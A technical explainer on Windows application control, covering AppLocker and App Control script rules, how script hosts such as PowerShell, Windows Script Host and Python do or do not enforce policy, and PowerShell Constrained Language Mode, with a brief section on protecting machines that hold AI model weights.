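# PowerShell Constrained Language Mode, AMSI and Script Rules in Windows Application Control

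## Why approving an interpreter approves every script it runs

Application control is a security measure that allows only approved code to run on a machine. An organisation writes a policy, a set of rules defining which programs are approved, and the operating system refuses to start any others. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a list of authorised applications and their components a whitelist, though many people now say allowlist. Antivirus software has the opposite default. It lets a program run unless it recognises the program as harmful, so it can miss new malware.

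The case for the stricter default is that a process gets the same access to data as the user who runs it, as Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* explains. If an accountant opens a malicious attachment, the program inside can read, delete or send away every file that the accountant could. Once the program is running, its requests look like the accountant's own, so the best time to stop it is before it starts.

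Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* (2017) cited the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, among the bodies that rate application control as one of the most effective defences against malware in executable files. In the same post, Microsoft estimated that only about 20% of its customers used any form of it, often on only some of their devices, because a complete list of allowed software is hard to write and keep current. That figure is old and comes from the vendor. The high rating applies to executable files, the .exe and .dll files that hold compiled code, and not to scripts.

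### How a rule recognises a program

A rule needs some way of identifying a program file, and the Windows products offer three main ones.

A signer rule, which AppLocker (the older of the two Windows products) calls a publisher rule, identifies files by the digital signature that a software company attaches to them. The signature shows whose key signed the file and that nobody has altered the file since. A rule can also check the file's product name and version number, so a policy can approve everything from one company or only one product. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* describes these rules as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules, but usable only for signed files.

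A hash rule identifies a file by a short, fixed-length number that Windows computes from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the number, so the rule matches only one version of one file. Administrators therefore have to update the rule each time the vendor releases a new version, according to Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*.

A path rule approves any file in a given folder. It is the easiest kind of rule to write and the weakest, because it doesn't check the file's contents, and anyone who can write to the folder can put another program there. App Control, the newer product, gained path rules with the Windows 10 May 2019 Update. Microsoft's later post titled *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* describes how, by default, App Control checks when a program runs that only administrators can write to its location. According to Microsoft, the Australian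 Cyber Security Centre accepts all three kinds of rule but attaches a condition about file permissions to path rules.

Windows applies these rules when it loads code. Microsoft's *AppLocker Architecture and Components*, from the time of Windows 8.1, describes the steps. When a user starts a program, AppLocker works out the attributes of the program's main file, attaches them to the new process's access token (the record of what that process may do) and compares them with the policy. If the program later loads a DLL, a library of compiled code, AppLocker repeats the comparison for that file, and Windows either continues or stops the process. App Control checks code in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early enough in the boot sequence to cover hardware drivers as well.

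Both products check a file when it loads, and the check does not cover what the program does afterwards. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* warns that AppLocker does not control an application's behaviour after launch, and advises administrators to examine each application thoroughly before they allow it.

### The gap

An interpreter is a program that runs scripts, which are instructions written as text. Microsoft calls such a program a script host.

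The Chromium Projects' *Shell scripts & noexec mounts*, a guide for developers of Google's ChromeOS, shows the consequence with a script that only prints "hi". ChromeOS, a Linux system, marks the parts of the disk that hold changeable data as "noexec". The kernel then blocks programs stored there from running, an effect close to that of a path rule. A user saves the script in one of these places and tries to run it directly, but the kernel denies permission. The user then passes the same file to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and "hi" appears on the screen.

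The kernel worked correctly in the second attempt. The only program it had to check was the shell, which sits in an approved location. The shell then opened the script for reading, as a text editor would, and the kernel does not treat reading a text file as running a program. The script's instructions therefore ran inside a process that had already passed the check. The Chromium Projects add that the same thing happens with every program that accepts code while it runs, including Python and Perl.

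App Control policies on Windows have the same problem. Suppose a policy allows python.exe, the Python interpreter, by its hash. The kernel can then confirm that the interpreter is exactly the approved file, and it can check each compiled library the interpreter loads. Neither check covers the script, which Broadcom's *CB Defense* (a support note for a security product) describes as a text file that a separate program opens read-only. A stricter rule for the interpreter therefore does not help. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, if a policy allows a script host that does not check the policy, it implicitly allows every script that runs through that host. Such hosts include many third-party Java and Python engines.

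AppLocker has the same limit with Perl scripts and Microsoft Office macros. It can control them only if the host process calls AppLocker before running the code and then enforces its decision, and some hosts never call it.

Even if every host checked script files against the policy, some code would escape the check because it was never in a file. People type commands straight into an interpreter, one program can feed text to another while both are running, and a script can assemble code in memory as a string and then execute it. In *Script execution control*, a 2024 letter proposing new checks to the Linux kernel developers, Salaün explains that when Python opens a script file itself, it can check that file with the kernel. When the text arrives from the keyboard or another program, Salaün writes, "there is no way to reliably identify the origin of the script", and a secure system should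 be able to forbid such input. Dower (2017), in *PEP 551*, a since-withdrawn proposal about Python security, also noted that Python's ability to run code supplied as data defeats lists of approved applications.

Some interpreters limit what a script can do. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* gives the example of JavaScript in a web browser, where the browser should already prevent the code from harming the user's environment. Python has no such confinement. According to the same document, a Python script on a server can make any system call (any request to the kernel) and reach arbitrary files. Within the permissions of the account that runs it, a Python script can do almost everything a compiled program can. Restricting compiled programs while leaving Python open therefore gives rather little protection against an attacker who is willing to write in Python.

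ChromeOS developers dealt with this problem by removing as many interpreters as they could and, by default, blocking attempts to install packages such as Python and Perl. They also modified the remaining shells to check where a script file is stored and refuse to run it from a noexec location, so the second attempt in the demonstration fails too. According to the Chromium Projects, the modified shells do not catch every indirect route and are meant to stop common and accidental mistakes. Removing interpreters is more thorough, but it suits only systems whose users can do without them.

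### PowerShell, Python and the Windows products

PowerShell is Microsoft's command shell and scripting language for managing Windows machines, and administrators can seldom do without it. A PowerShell script can use .NET, Microsoft's large library of ready-made code, and through .NET it can call the programming interfaces of Windows itself. An unrestricted PowerShell session is therefore about as capable as a compiled program.

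Python users normally run a program by giving its source text to the interpreter. Microsoft can decide how PowerShell treats an unapproved script, but it has no such control over Python, which an open-source community maintains. For script hosts made by others, Microsoft advises asking the vendor whether the host checks the policy.

AppLocker was introduced in Windows 7 and builds on an earlier Windows feature, Software Restriction Policies. It can apply different rules to different users of the same computer. Microsoft now provides only security fixes for AppLocker and recommends App Control instead.

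App Control for Business was introduced with Windows 10 and applies to the whole machine, including drivers, for all users. If an organisation digitally signs its policy, a local administrator needs access to the organisation's signing process to change it. With AppLocker, by contrast, a local administrator can add rules, which Windows merges with the organisation's.

App Control has had several names, and older documents still use them. In order of date:

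- 2009: AppLocker, with Windows 7
- 2015: Device Guard, with Windows 10; the part that enforced the policy was "configurable code integrity"
- October 2017: Windows Defender Application Control, or WDAC
- from late 2023: App Control for Business

The last three entries are a single line of development. Microsoft said it made the 2017 change to correct a misunderstanding. It had marketed Device Guard as the application policy combined with a separate kernel protection that needs particular hardware, and many customers concluded that they could not use the policy without that hardware. They could have used it on any Windows 10 machine. The latest name, App Control for Business, was in use by November 2023, when it appeared alongside WDAC in Microsoft's *Skilling snack*, a reading list for administrators. Microsoft's *WDAC and AppLocker Overview* still has the old abbreviation in its title but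 uses the new name in its text.

### Machines that hold model weights

The gap is most serious when a process can read something its owner could never get back, such as the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing them takes a great deal of computing and money, but they are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on other hardware, away from the developer's monitoring, and can train it further to remove the developer's restrictions. A company can cancel a stolen password or patch a flawed program, but it can't disable stolen weights, because the copy works without any further contact with the company. Encryption protects the files in storage, but a process that uses the model needs the weights in decrypted form. That process is usually a Python one, because PyTorch and JAX, two of the main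 frameworks for training and running models, are Python libraries with compiled code underneath. Banning Python from such a machine would in most cases mean rewriting the software that the machine exists to run. Most of these machines run Linux, where AppLocker and App Control are not available, but the gap is the same one that the ChromeOS script exposed.

### Three questions about a script

Only the script host can identify text it is about to run as code, so any control over scripts depends on the host. Windows has separate controls for deciding whether a script file may run, limiting what the script may do, and inspecting its contents.

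Script rules govern whether a script file may run. A host that supports them, which Microsoft calls an enlightened script host, checks the script against the AppLocker or App Control policy before running it and acts on the result. These details may change soon. In an event notice on Microsoft's community site, updated in March 2026, Poulsen advertises a "new script enforcement model" for App Control but does not describe it.

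Constrained Language Mode, a restricted form of PowerShell, limits what a script can do. It keeps commands and basic syntax but permits only a short list of object types, which blocks most of .NET and the Windows APIs. According to Microsoft, under an App Control policy PowerShell runs the scripts that the policy allows with the full language and everything else in the constrained mode. Defenders can therefore let unapproved scripts run with restrictions, and can also restrict typed commands, which have no file to approve.

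Windows provides the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) for checking the contents of scripts. It lets a script host pass code to the installed antivirus product before running it. Because the host supplies the text, the antivirus can scan code that was typed or built in memory. As with other antivirus scanning, code runs unless the scanner recognises it as harmful.

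## Writing script rules, and how each Windows script host obeys them

Administrators can have Windows check scripts with AppLocker, App Control, or both. AppLocker now gets only security fixes, so it is unlikely to gain new script checks.

Unlike App Control, AppLocker can give different users of one computer different rules and can block batch files (lists of commands for cmd.exe, Windows's older command prompt). When an administrator asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site (2025) how to block a file type without AppLocker, a moderator recommended AppLocker anyway. The moderator overstated App Control's limits by including .js files among the types it handles poorly, since the Windows program that normally runs them does check them against an App Control policy.

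### Script rules in AppLocker

AppLocker groups its rules into collections by file type. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* lists collections for executable files, scripts, installers, packaged apps and DLLs, and notes that the DLL collection is off by default. Rules for executables apply to every file in the Windows executable format, whatever its extension, because attackers can easily change the extension. A script is plain text with no comparable internal format, so Microsoft defines the script collection by extension.

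Microsoft's *Script rules in AppLocker* lists five file extensions that script rules cover: .ps1 for PowerShell, .bat and .cmd for batch files, .vbs for VBScript, and .js for JScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript. The list does not include Python's .py.

Each rule specifies a user or group and a condition, which can be a publisher, a path or a file hash. A company could let only its payroll staff run any script signed by the payroll vendor.

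Microsoft supplies three default script rules to start from, all of them path rules. One lets members of the local Administrators group run any script. The other two let everyone run scripts in the Windows folder and the Program Files folder.

Suppose an employee without administrator rights saves a .vbs file from an email to her Downloads folder. AppLocker does not allow the script because neither folder rule covers that location. She normally can't move it into Program Files either, because Windows stops ordinary users from writing there. An administrator who opens the same attachment gets no protection, since the first rule lets administrators run any script. The folder rules also cover every subfolder, so if ordinary users can write to one of those subfolders, they can run scripts from it.

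Microsoft explains that AppLocker offers no way to query its status, so PowerShell checks whether it is active by creating two temporary script files and trying to run them. If AppLocker blocks them, PowerShell puts the session into Constrained Language Mode. Unapproved scripts then run in that mode, while approved scripts run in Full Language Mode, with access to the whole language, .NET and the Windows APIs. This check can fail, and Patch My PC's *Windows 11 24H2 AppLocker PowerShell Constrained Language Broken* describes a fault that left scripts in Full Language Mode despite AppLocker's script rules.

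### Script rules in App Control

An App Control policy contains file rules and policy rules. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, file rules specify how to identify the applications an organisation trusts, while policy rules are switches that control settings such as audit mode, in which Windows records what it would have blocked without blocking it. The same file rules apply to scripts and programs, so there is no separate script collection to fill in.

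Organisations can use a Microsoft tool to convert existing AppLocker rules to App Control rules, but the converted rules can apply to more people. Sutherland, a Microsoft employee answering a question under Poulsen's event notice, explained that an App Control policy applies to the whole machine, so a rule that AppLocker applied to one group becomes a rule for everyone. For example, a script that AppLocker reserved for the payroll team becomes available to all staff.

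AppLocker and App Control also check signatures differently. A signing certificate gets its authority through a chain of certificates that leads up to a root certificate. App Control requires the complete chain, while AppLocker's publisher rules do not follow it to the root. Because the old rule has no root to copy, the converter inserts a stand-in for all the certificate authorities in Microsoft's Trusted Root Program. A converted rule is therefore looser than one an administrator writes for a particular authority. Sutherland said that conversion usually gets an organisation most of the way, and advised testing the result thoroughly before deploying it.

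Signed scripts need the policy's approval, as signed programs do, but their root certificate must also be in the device's store of trusted roots. Windows validates script signatures with a function called WinVerifyTrust. If an organisation signs its software with an internal certificate authority, as many do, and writes a rule for that signature but forgets to install the root certificate on its laptops, its programs will run but its scripts will fail the check.

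Since the Windows 10 May 2019 Update, a machine can have several policies at once. Microsoft's *Delivering major enhancements in Windows Defender Application Control* divides them into base policies and supplemental policies. If there are two base policies, both must allow a file before it can run. A supplemental policy adds to what one base policy allows, and Windows ignores any deny rules in it. A rule that forbids a particular script therefore has to go in a base policy.

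Writing rules for PowerShell code is laborious because a script is seldom a single file. It usually loads modules, which are packages of ready-made commands, and modules load other modules. The policy must allow all of them, including their manifest files, before they can run with the full language. Module authors must also list by name the commands they make available. A module that lists none loads but provides no commands, and one that uses a wildcard to mean "all of them" fails to load. Microsoft's own products need such rules too. Defender for Endpoint, its security monitoring service, relies on PowerShell scripts, and some of its features don't work as expected unless the policy allows those scripts. Microsoft publishes instructions for writing the rules.

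### How a script host checks a file

With the rules in place, everything depends on the exchange between Windows and the script host, which Microsoft calls a handshake. In its current form it goes like this:

1. The host opens the script file. Windows gives it a handle, a reference that the host uses for everything it does with that open file.
2. The host passes the handle to Windows, together with an identifier that shows which host is making the request.
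3. Windows compares the file with the active policies and records the answer in an event log.
4. Windows returns the answer to the host.
5. The host runs the script, runs it with restrictions or refuses to run it.

The last step takes place entirely inside the host. The Windows kernel loads the code in an .exe file, so it can block the program before it starts. A script host, however, already has the script open and can read all of it by the time Windows returns its decision. Windows cannot intervene after that, so the restriction applies only if the host's programmers wrote code to enforce it.

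When a policy doesn't allow a script, the event log can be misleading because it records the script as "blocked" even if the host then ran it with restrictions. The event records only the answer Windows gave the host, so an administrator has to know how that host behaves to tell what happened next.

#### The older call

The older function for checking enforcement is WldpGetLockdownPolicy. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, PowerShell calls it to find the enforcement state of the whole machine and of a particular file. Each state is none, audit or enforce.

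The results "enforce", "audit" and "none" make more sense for a machine than for a file. For a file, "enforce" means that the policy does not allow it, so Windows PowerShell 5.1 runs it in Constrained Language Mode. The file runs in Full Language Mode if the result is "none" or "audit", with a few restrictions for "none" and no restrictions for "audit". PowerShell does not refuse to run the file for any of these results.

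#### The newer call

Microsoft introduced a replacement, WldpCanExecuteFile, which requires Windows 11 build 22621 or later. It has three answers, and PowerShell treats them as follows:

- **Allowed:** PowerShell runs the file in Full Language Mode, again with a few restrictions.
- **Blocked:** the policy disallows the file, and PowerShell stops with an error.
- **Require sandbox:** the policy does not approve the file but lets it run under restriction, which for PowerShell means Constrained Language Mode.

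PowerShell has used the newer call since version 7.3. It still uses the older one to check the state of the whole machine, and to check files if Windows does not provide the newer one. Windows PowerShell 5.1 does not support the newer call, so one policy can produce different results on a single computer. If a policy disallows a script outright, PowerShell 7.3 on an up-to-date Windows 11 machine refuses to run it, while Windows PowerShell 5.1 on the same machine runs it in Constrained Language Mode.

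The newer call also lets the host attach a line of text for the administrator, such as the reason for running the file. If Windows denies the request, it writes the text to the event log. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* says the text should be under 4 kilobytes.

A host's programmers can easily misread this function's result because it reports two things separately. Its return value shows whether the request worked, and a second value holds the policy's answer. A request about a forbidden script can succeed with "blocked" as the answer, so a host that checks only the return value would treat the script as allowed.

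#### Open handles and stored answers

Microsoft insists on a handle, although a file name would be simpler, because an attacker could replace the file between the check and the read. If the host passed a name, Windows would open the file, find that its hash matched a rule and report that it was allowed. The host would then open the file by name to read it. If an attacker had put a different file under that name in the meantime, the host would run the attacker's script. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

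A handle removes the need to open the file a second time. It stays attached to the file the host opened, even if somebody later gives the name to another file, so Windows checks the same file the host reads. Another program can still change the file's contents while it is open, unless the host denies other programs write access when it opens the file.

For the same reason, a host should not store answers. If it runs a maintenance script every hour and reuses the first answer, the file may have changed between runs. Microsoft tells programmers to assume that permission ends when the host closes the handle, so the next run needs a new handle and a new request.

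A script host can also ask Windows to check code that isn't in a file, such as text that came from the network or that a script assembled while running. It does this with WldpCanExecuteBuffer for code in memory and WldpCanExecuteStream for code that arrives as a stream of data. As with files, Windows can check this code only if the host submits it.

### Three options that decide how much a policy covers

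Administrators turn policy options on and off with Microsoft's policy wizard or the PowerShell command Set-RuleOption. Each option has a number and a name, and setting an option whose name begins with "Disabled" turns something off.

Option 0, Enabled:UMCI (user-mode code integrity), extends a policy to user-mode code, which is all code that runs outside the Windows kernel. Without it, a policy covers drivers and other kernel code but not ordinary programs, and script enforcement does not apply. *Windows Defender application control*, the Australian Signals Directorate's design for government systems, turns the option on so that the policy restricts both kinds of code.

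Script checks are on by default in every policy. Option 11, Disabled:Script Enforcement, turns them off for PowerShell scripts, scripts that run in Windows Script Host and installer packages. Microsoft began to support the option properly in 2019 because customers wanted to control programs and drivers first and scripts later. This makes a rollout easier, but an organisation that never turns script enforcement back on still lets anyone run an unrestricted PowerShell script, even though it controls .exe files. Microsoft warns against using the option on Windows Server 2016 and the 1607 long-term release of Windows 10, where it causes unexpected behaviour.

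Interactive PowerShell goes into Constrained Language Mode when at least one policy with user-mode coverage is in force and at least one active policy, even one in audit mode, has script enforcement on. Suppose an organisation enforces policy A, which has option 11 set and so controls programs but not scripts. It then adds policy B in audit mode, without option 11, to find out which scripts a stricter policy would affect. Every administrator who opens PowerShell on those machines now has a restricted session, even though policy B is only auditing. To restore the full language, the organisation has to set option 11 in policy B as well.

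Option 19, Enabled:Dynamic Code Security, covers code that .NET loads or creates while a program is running. Researchers had found that programs could use these .NET abilities to bypass App Control. According to Microsoft's *App Control and .NET*, with the option on, the policy applies to libraries that .NET loads from the internet or a network share. .NET also detects tampering with code it has generated and saved to disk, and blocks the altered version. It always blocks some kinds of code, including unsigned libraries that a program builds with the .NET feature Reflection.Emit.

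Microsoft describes option 19 as protection against "second order" attacks, in which an attacker who can already run code on the machine tries to stay there or hide. The option can also disrupt legitimate software, because a program usually stops or crashes when App Control blocks its dynamic code. Administrators can test for such problems in audit mode only on Windows 11 24H2, Windows Server 2025 and later versions. On older versions, setting option 19 in an audit-mode policy turns the protection on at once, so a policy meant only to gather information can crash business applications.

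.NET tries two methods of running generated code, and each refusal under this option produces event 3114. A single event means that the first method failed and the second probably worked, so Microsoft advises ignoring it. Two events for the same code within milliseconds of each other indicate that the code was blocked.

.NET also works with App Control through a mechanism separate from option 19. Developers usually distribute .NET programs in an intermediate form, which .NET compiles into native code for the machine's processor. The native file is unsigned and matches no rule, so .NET checks that the original file passes the policy before compiling it, then attaches a marker to the native file that App Control accepts as proof of approval. Any change to the policy invalidates the marker. App Control then blocks the native file, and the program runs slightly slower from the original file until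 .NET can compile it again.

### What each host does with the answer

Windows script hosts differ considerably in how they handle unapproved scripts. The table follows Microsoft's description of script enforcement, with the newer PowerShell behaviour added. It assumes a policy in force with option 0 set and option 11 not set.

| Host or feature | What it checks | What happens to unapproved code |
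|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, script files | Each script, module and manifest | Runs in Constrained Language Mode; version 7.3 and later can also refuse it |
| PowerShell, typed commands | Whether policies are active on the machine | Runs in Constrained Language Mode |
| Windows Script Host (wscript.exe and cscript.exe) | Each script | The host refuses to run it |
| MSHTA and MSXML | Only whether a policy with script enforcement is active | The host refuses all code, approved or not |
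| cmd.exe and batch files | App Control does not control them directly | Runs, but App Control checks the programs that it starts |
| COM objects | Each object, against a list of allowed objects | Windows refuses objects that are not on the list |
| Unenlightened hosts, such as many Python and Java engines | Nothing | Runs without restriction |

MSHTA runs HTML applications, which are web pages that behave like desktop programs and have the same access to the computer as the user. MSXML is a Microsoft library for handling XML files, and it can run script code inside them. Microsoft blocks code in both whenever script enforcement is active, even in audit mode. If a company still depends on an old HTML application, it will stop working as soon as an audit trial begins, even though the trial is meant to block nothing. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* lists such behaviour among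 the changes administrators can expect in audit mode.

Windows programs offer their functions to one another through the Component Object Model (COM). A script can use a COM object to work with files, control another application or start a program, so an approved host with unlimited access to COM objects would be very powerful. App Control has a built-in list of the objects it allows. Administrators have been able to add to this list since 2019, and option 11 does not turn it off. PowerShell 7.2 introduced a similar restriction for AppLocker that stops scripts on a locked-down machine from using COM objects.

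The list can make faults hard to trace. Each COM object has an identifying number, and .NET does not load certain objects if the number the software registered differs from the one Windows calculates. The user then gets a general error message, and Windows logs nothing.

#### Batch files

According to Microsoft, App Control does not directly control batch files but does check anything they try to run, so a batch file that starts an unapproved program will fail at that line. It can still use commands built into cmd.exe, such as those that copy and delete files. Microsoft recommends blocking cmd.exe where nobody needs it, or allowing it only when a particular approved program starts it.

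In February 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7939 (Dev Channel)* (2026) introduced a setting for test versions of Windows that stops a batch file from changing while it runs. An optional update at the end of April brought the setting to ordinary Windows 11 machines (Microsoft, *April 30, 2026—KB5083631 (OS Builds 26200.8328 and 26100.8328) Preview*, 2026). Administrators can turn it on in the Windows registry, and App Control policy authors can do so through a policy file. It closes the same kind of gap as the open handle by preventing an attacker from swapping the file's contents during execution.

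The setting also raises a question about the table, because it implies that cmd.exe already checks batch file signatures in some way. According to Brink's *Enable or Disable Enhanced Security and Performance for Batch and CMD files*, a guide on a Windows users' forum, when the setting and code integrity are both on, Windows needs to validate the signature only once, instead of for every statement in the batch file. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that App Control does not directly control batch files. The statement may be out of date, or the check may have no effect on whether the file runs. Until Microsoft clarifies this, it is safer to assume that an unapproved batch file will run, and to test that assumption on the version of Windows in use.

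### One unapproved task in five hosts

The differences are easier to see when every host gets the same task. In this example, a Windows 11 laptop has the policy that the table assumes, which allows the programs that come with Windows, PowerShell 7.4 and a standard installation of Python that the administrator approved by its publisher's signature. A user receives a small script that no rule covers. It copies a spreadsheet from the Documents folder to a shared folder, then calls a Windows API directly to display a message. The copying represents data theft, and the message represents the more technical things that attackers do through the same APIs. Each host gets a version of the script in a language it supports.

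PowerShell opens the file and passes the handle to Windows, which replies that the script needs a sandbox, so PowerShell runs it in Constrained Language Mode. The copy succeeds because ordinary commands still work in that mode and the user has permission to read the spreadsheet. The message does not appear because the script has to define new .NET code to reach the interface, which Constrained Language Mode forbids. The event log contains a "blocked" event for the script, even though it ran and copied the spreadsheet.

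When Windows Script Host is given a VBScript version of the script, it checks whether the policy allows the file. The policy does not, so the host stops before running the first line, and neither of the script's steps happens.

The user then puts the same VBScript code into an HTML application and opens it with MSHTA, which runs none of the code. MSHTA would still not run it if the administrator signed the application and added a rule to allow it.

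In a batch file the copy succeeds again, since copy is a built-in command of cmd.exe. The batch language can't call a Windows programming interface, so the file has to start another program to display the message. App Control blocks that program if it is an unapproved .exe file. If the program is PowerShell, the commands the batch file passes to it run in Constrained Language Mode.

The kernel approves python.exe and its libraries, and the interpreter then runs the script, which calls the Windows API through a module in Python's standard library. The event log has no record of the script because this copy of Python did not request a policy check on it. An investigator who searched the log for blocked scripts would find the attempts in PowerShell and Windows Script Host but not the Python script, the only one that succeeded completely.

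Whether a script is blocked depends on the program that opens it rather than its extension, so a policy cannot simply list dangerous file types. Windows Script Host blocks an unapproved .js file, but a third-party JavaScript engine that never checks the policy would run the same file in full.

### Approving a host means trusting its code

Allowing an ordinary program means judging that it is safe to start. Allowing a script host also means relying on it to query Windows correctly each time, interpret the result correctly and restrict the script without leaving a way around the restrictions. A mistake in any of these steps can let unapproved code run, even if the policy is correct and Windows returns the right result.

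According to Microsoft, Windows PowerShell 5.1 was the first version to support App Control. A rule that approves every Microsoft-signed file with the PowerShell name could also approve an older version that makes no checks. The administrator can prevent this by adding a minimum version to the rule.

App Control uses the same cooperative arrangement for matters other than scripts. A policy can contain settings for particular applications, which those applications must read and enforce themselves. Microsoft's *Understanding App Control Policy Settings* gives the example of a fictional company, Contoso, whose application can run macros. The application checks a setting called DisableMacroExecution when it runs, and customers who don't want macros turn the setting on in their policy. If the customer has signed the policy and the machine uses secure boot, which checks the software that starts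 the computer, a local administrator cannot tamper with the setting.

The new enforcement model that Poulsen's notice advertised in March 2026 is supposed to bring "consistent behavior across script hosts" and let developers move away from older functions. If it does, several rows of the table will change, but the common rules would still not apply to a host whose developers never adopted them.

For those hosts, an administrator can make decisions only about the interpreter as a whole. The bluntest choice is to leave it out of the policy. The fact sheet *AppLocker* notes that blocking perl.exe prevents any Perl script from running. If people need the interpreter and its vendor has no version that checks the policy, the administrator can use App Control to allow it only when a particular approved program starts it, as Microsoft suggests for cmd.exe. This gives users and attackers fewer ways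 to reach the interpreter, but any script it runs is still unrestricted.

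## Limiting unapproved PowerShell with Constrained Language Mode

Constrained Language Mode lets people keep using PowerShell without the parts of the language that would let them run arbitrary code. Blocking all unapproved code would make the shell useless, because it would reject every typed command.

### From Windows RT to four language modes

Microsoft designed the mode for Windows RT, an edition of Windows for devices with ARM processors. Windows RT accepted only apps that Microsoft had signed and certified, a limit enforced by a feature called User Mode Code Integrity (UMCI), which also gives App Control's option 0 its name. Windows RT included PowerShell, and with full access to .NET a user could have written programs in it that UMCI would otherwise have blocked. According to Microsoft's *about_Windows_RT*, every PowerShell session on Windows RT 8.1 therefore ran in the constrained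 mode. An older Microsoft help text, quoted by the PowerShell blog SID-500 (2023), also states that the mode was meant to stop users from circumventing UMCI through PowerShell.

The mode arrived with PowerShell 3.0 and was available on other editions of Windows too. Microsoft's *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker* dates its use at interactive prompts under an AppLocker policy to version 5.0. It is one of four language modes, which Microsoft describes in its reference page on the subject:

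| Mode | What the user can write | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FullLanguage | Everything | Ordinary sessions, and approved scripts under a policy |
| ConstrainedLanguage | Commands and ordinary scripting, with a short list of object types | Typed commands and unapproved scripts under a policy |
| RestrictedLanguage | Commands, but no assignments, method calls or blocks of script | Module manifests, the files that describe a module |
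| NoLanguage | Commands only, with no scripts or variables | Remote sessions limited to particular tasks |

A user can check the mode by reading the LanguageMode property, and PowerShell 7.4 also announces constrained mode when it starts. In the two most restrictive modes, the user can't read properties and can learn the mode only from the resulting error message.

### What the mode keeps

Variables, loops, conditions, functions, arrays and error handling work in Constrained Language Mode. So do PowerShell commands, called cmdlets, and native programs, provided the application control policy allows them. With a few exceptions, the commands in the modules that come with Windows keep full access to the system, so an administrator can restart a service, search an event log or change a user's account much as before.

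She can also delete a folder of records by mistake or on purpose. The mode only stops people from using PowerShell to run arbitrary code. It doesn't reduce anyone's permissions, which is why the unapproved script on the example laptop could copy a spreadsheet to a shared folder.

Even so, Constrained Language Mode hinders a good deal of malicious PowerShell. In *Easily Lock Down PowerShell v3 via GPO*, MattG (2012) reported that none of the malicious tools he had contributed to PowerSploit, a collection of PowerShell attack scripts, had so far worked in the mode. This is one contributor's experience from 2012, when the mode was new and attackers had little reason to work around it.

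### What the mode removes, and why

Nearly everything in PowerShell is a .NET object. Each object has a type, which determines what data it holds and what actions, called methods, it can perform. In Full Language Mode, a script can name any .NET type, create an object of that type and call its methods. Many of these types can call Win32, the basic programming interface of Windows.

Microsoft therefore limits scripts to approved types. A list of dangerous types would have to be complete to work, and .NET is very large. The reference page lists fewer than a hundred permitted type names. They cover text, numbers, dates, network addresses, XML and the labels that programmers attach to function parameters, along with objects for managing Windows and its directory of users. Scripts cannot create objects of any other type, call their methods (except ToString, which turns an object into text) or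 change their properties.

The remaining large restrictions close other ways of reaching the types that the list leaves out:

- **Add-Type.** This command compiles source code, for example in C#, or loads a compiled library. With it, a script could define a new type that calls any Windows interface.
- **Classes.** The class keyword lets a programmer define a type in PowerShell itself. According to Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017), a post by the PowerShell team, such classes amount to arbitrary C# type definitions, so they would bring back what the limit on Add-Type took away.
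- **COM objects.** These can expose Win32 functions whose programmers probably never prepared them for hostile callers. The reference page permits three: a dictionary, an object for working with files, and a text-pattern matcher.
- **Type conversion.** When PowerShell converts the text "192.0.2.1" into an IP address, it creates an object and runs the type's constructor, the code that sets up a new object. If a script could convert a value to any type, it could run any constructor without ever asking to create an object. PowerShell therefore converts values only to permitted types, of which IP address is one.
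- **Invoke-Expression.** This command takes text and runs it as code. PowerShell can't tell whether the text came from a trustworthy place, so it always runs the result in Constrained Language Mode.

The last restriction also affects approved scripts. If a script running in Full Language Mode builds a command as text and passes it to Invoke-Expression, that command runs in Constrained Language Mode.

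Many smaller restrictions deal with features that could smuggle code past the larger ones. The reasons in this table are those that Microsoft gives.

| Feature | Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ScheduledJob module | Disabled when a policy is in force, since May 2018 | It rebuilds .NET objects from stored data, and attackers can exploit that process |
| Configuration keyword | Disabled | Attackers could use it to inject code |
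| Workflows written in XAML, a markup language | Only those supplied with Windows run | PowerShell has no means of constraining them |
| Command completers, which finish a half-typed command | Always constrained | PowerShell does not check that they are trustworthy |
| Start-Job, which runs work in a second process | Unavailable if the machine has no policy | The second process would have the full language |
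| Variables that reach into every scope | Disabled | They could interfere with trusted commands |

Administrators who used ScheduledJob can use the ordinary Windows Task Scheduler instead, or the PowerShell module that controls it.

Microsoft's pages differ on what Constrained Language Mode blocks. The 2017 post lists COM objects, type conversion and Add-Type as blocked. According to the reference page, the mode permits three COM objects and conversion to approved types, and Add-Type can load signed libraries but not compile source code. Microsoft's current App Control page, however, lists Add-Type as disallowed. The 2017 post is probably outdated or simplified on COM objects and type conversion. Because the pages conflict on Add-Type, an administrator whose unapproved script uses it to load a signed library has to test the script on the version in use.

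### Approved and unapproved code in one session

Suppose an App Control policy on a server puts an administrator's PowerShell session in Constrained Language Mode. She runs Install-WindowsFeature, a command that adds Windows components. The command's module comes with Windows and has Microsoft's signature, so if the policy allows signed Windows files, PowerShell runs the module's code in Full Language Mode. Her prompt is still constrained when the command finishes. A module she wrote herself would run in Constrained Language Mode if no rule covered it.

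The arrangement works only if each function keeps the language mode in which PowerShell loaded it, whoever calls it. Because this creates a boundary inside the session, Microsoft has to prevent unapproved code from accessing the internals of approved code, and approved code from using anything an attacker has left in the session.

**Dot-sourcing** is the most direct way for code to cross between language modes. A script that runs another script normally receives only its results. If the programmer puts a dot in front of the file name, PowerShell brings all of the file's functions and variables into the current script, as if their text had been pasted in. An unapproved script could use this to acquire every function in an approved one, including those that run with the full language. PowerShell therefore reports an error when a script dot-sources a file that runs in a different mode. The user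 can still run the approved file without the dot, because its contents then stay separate.

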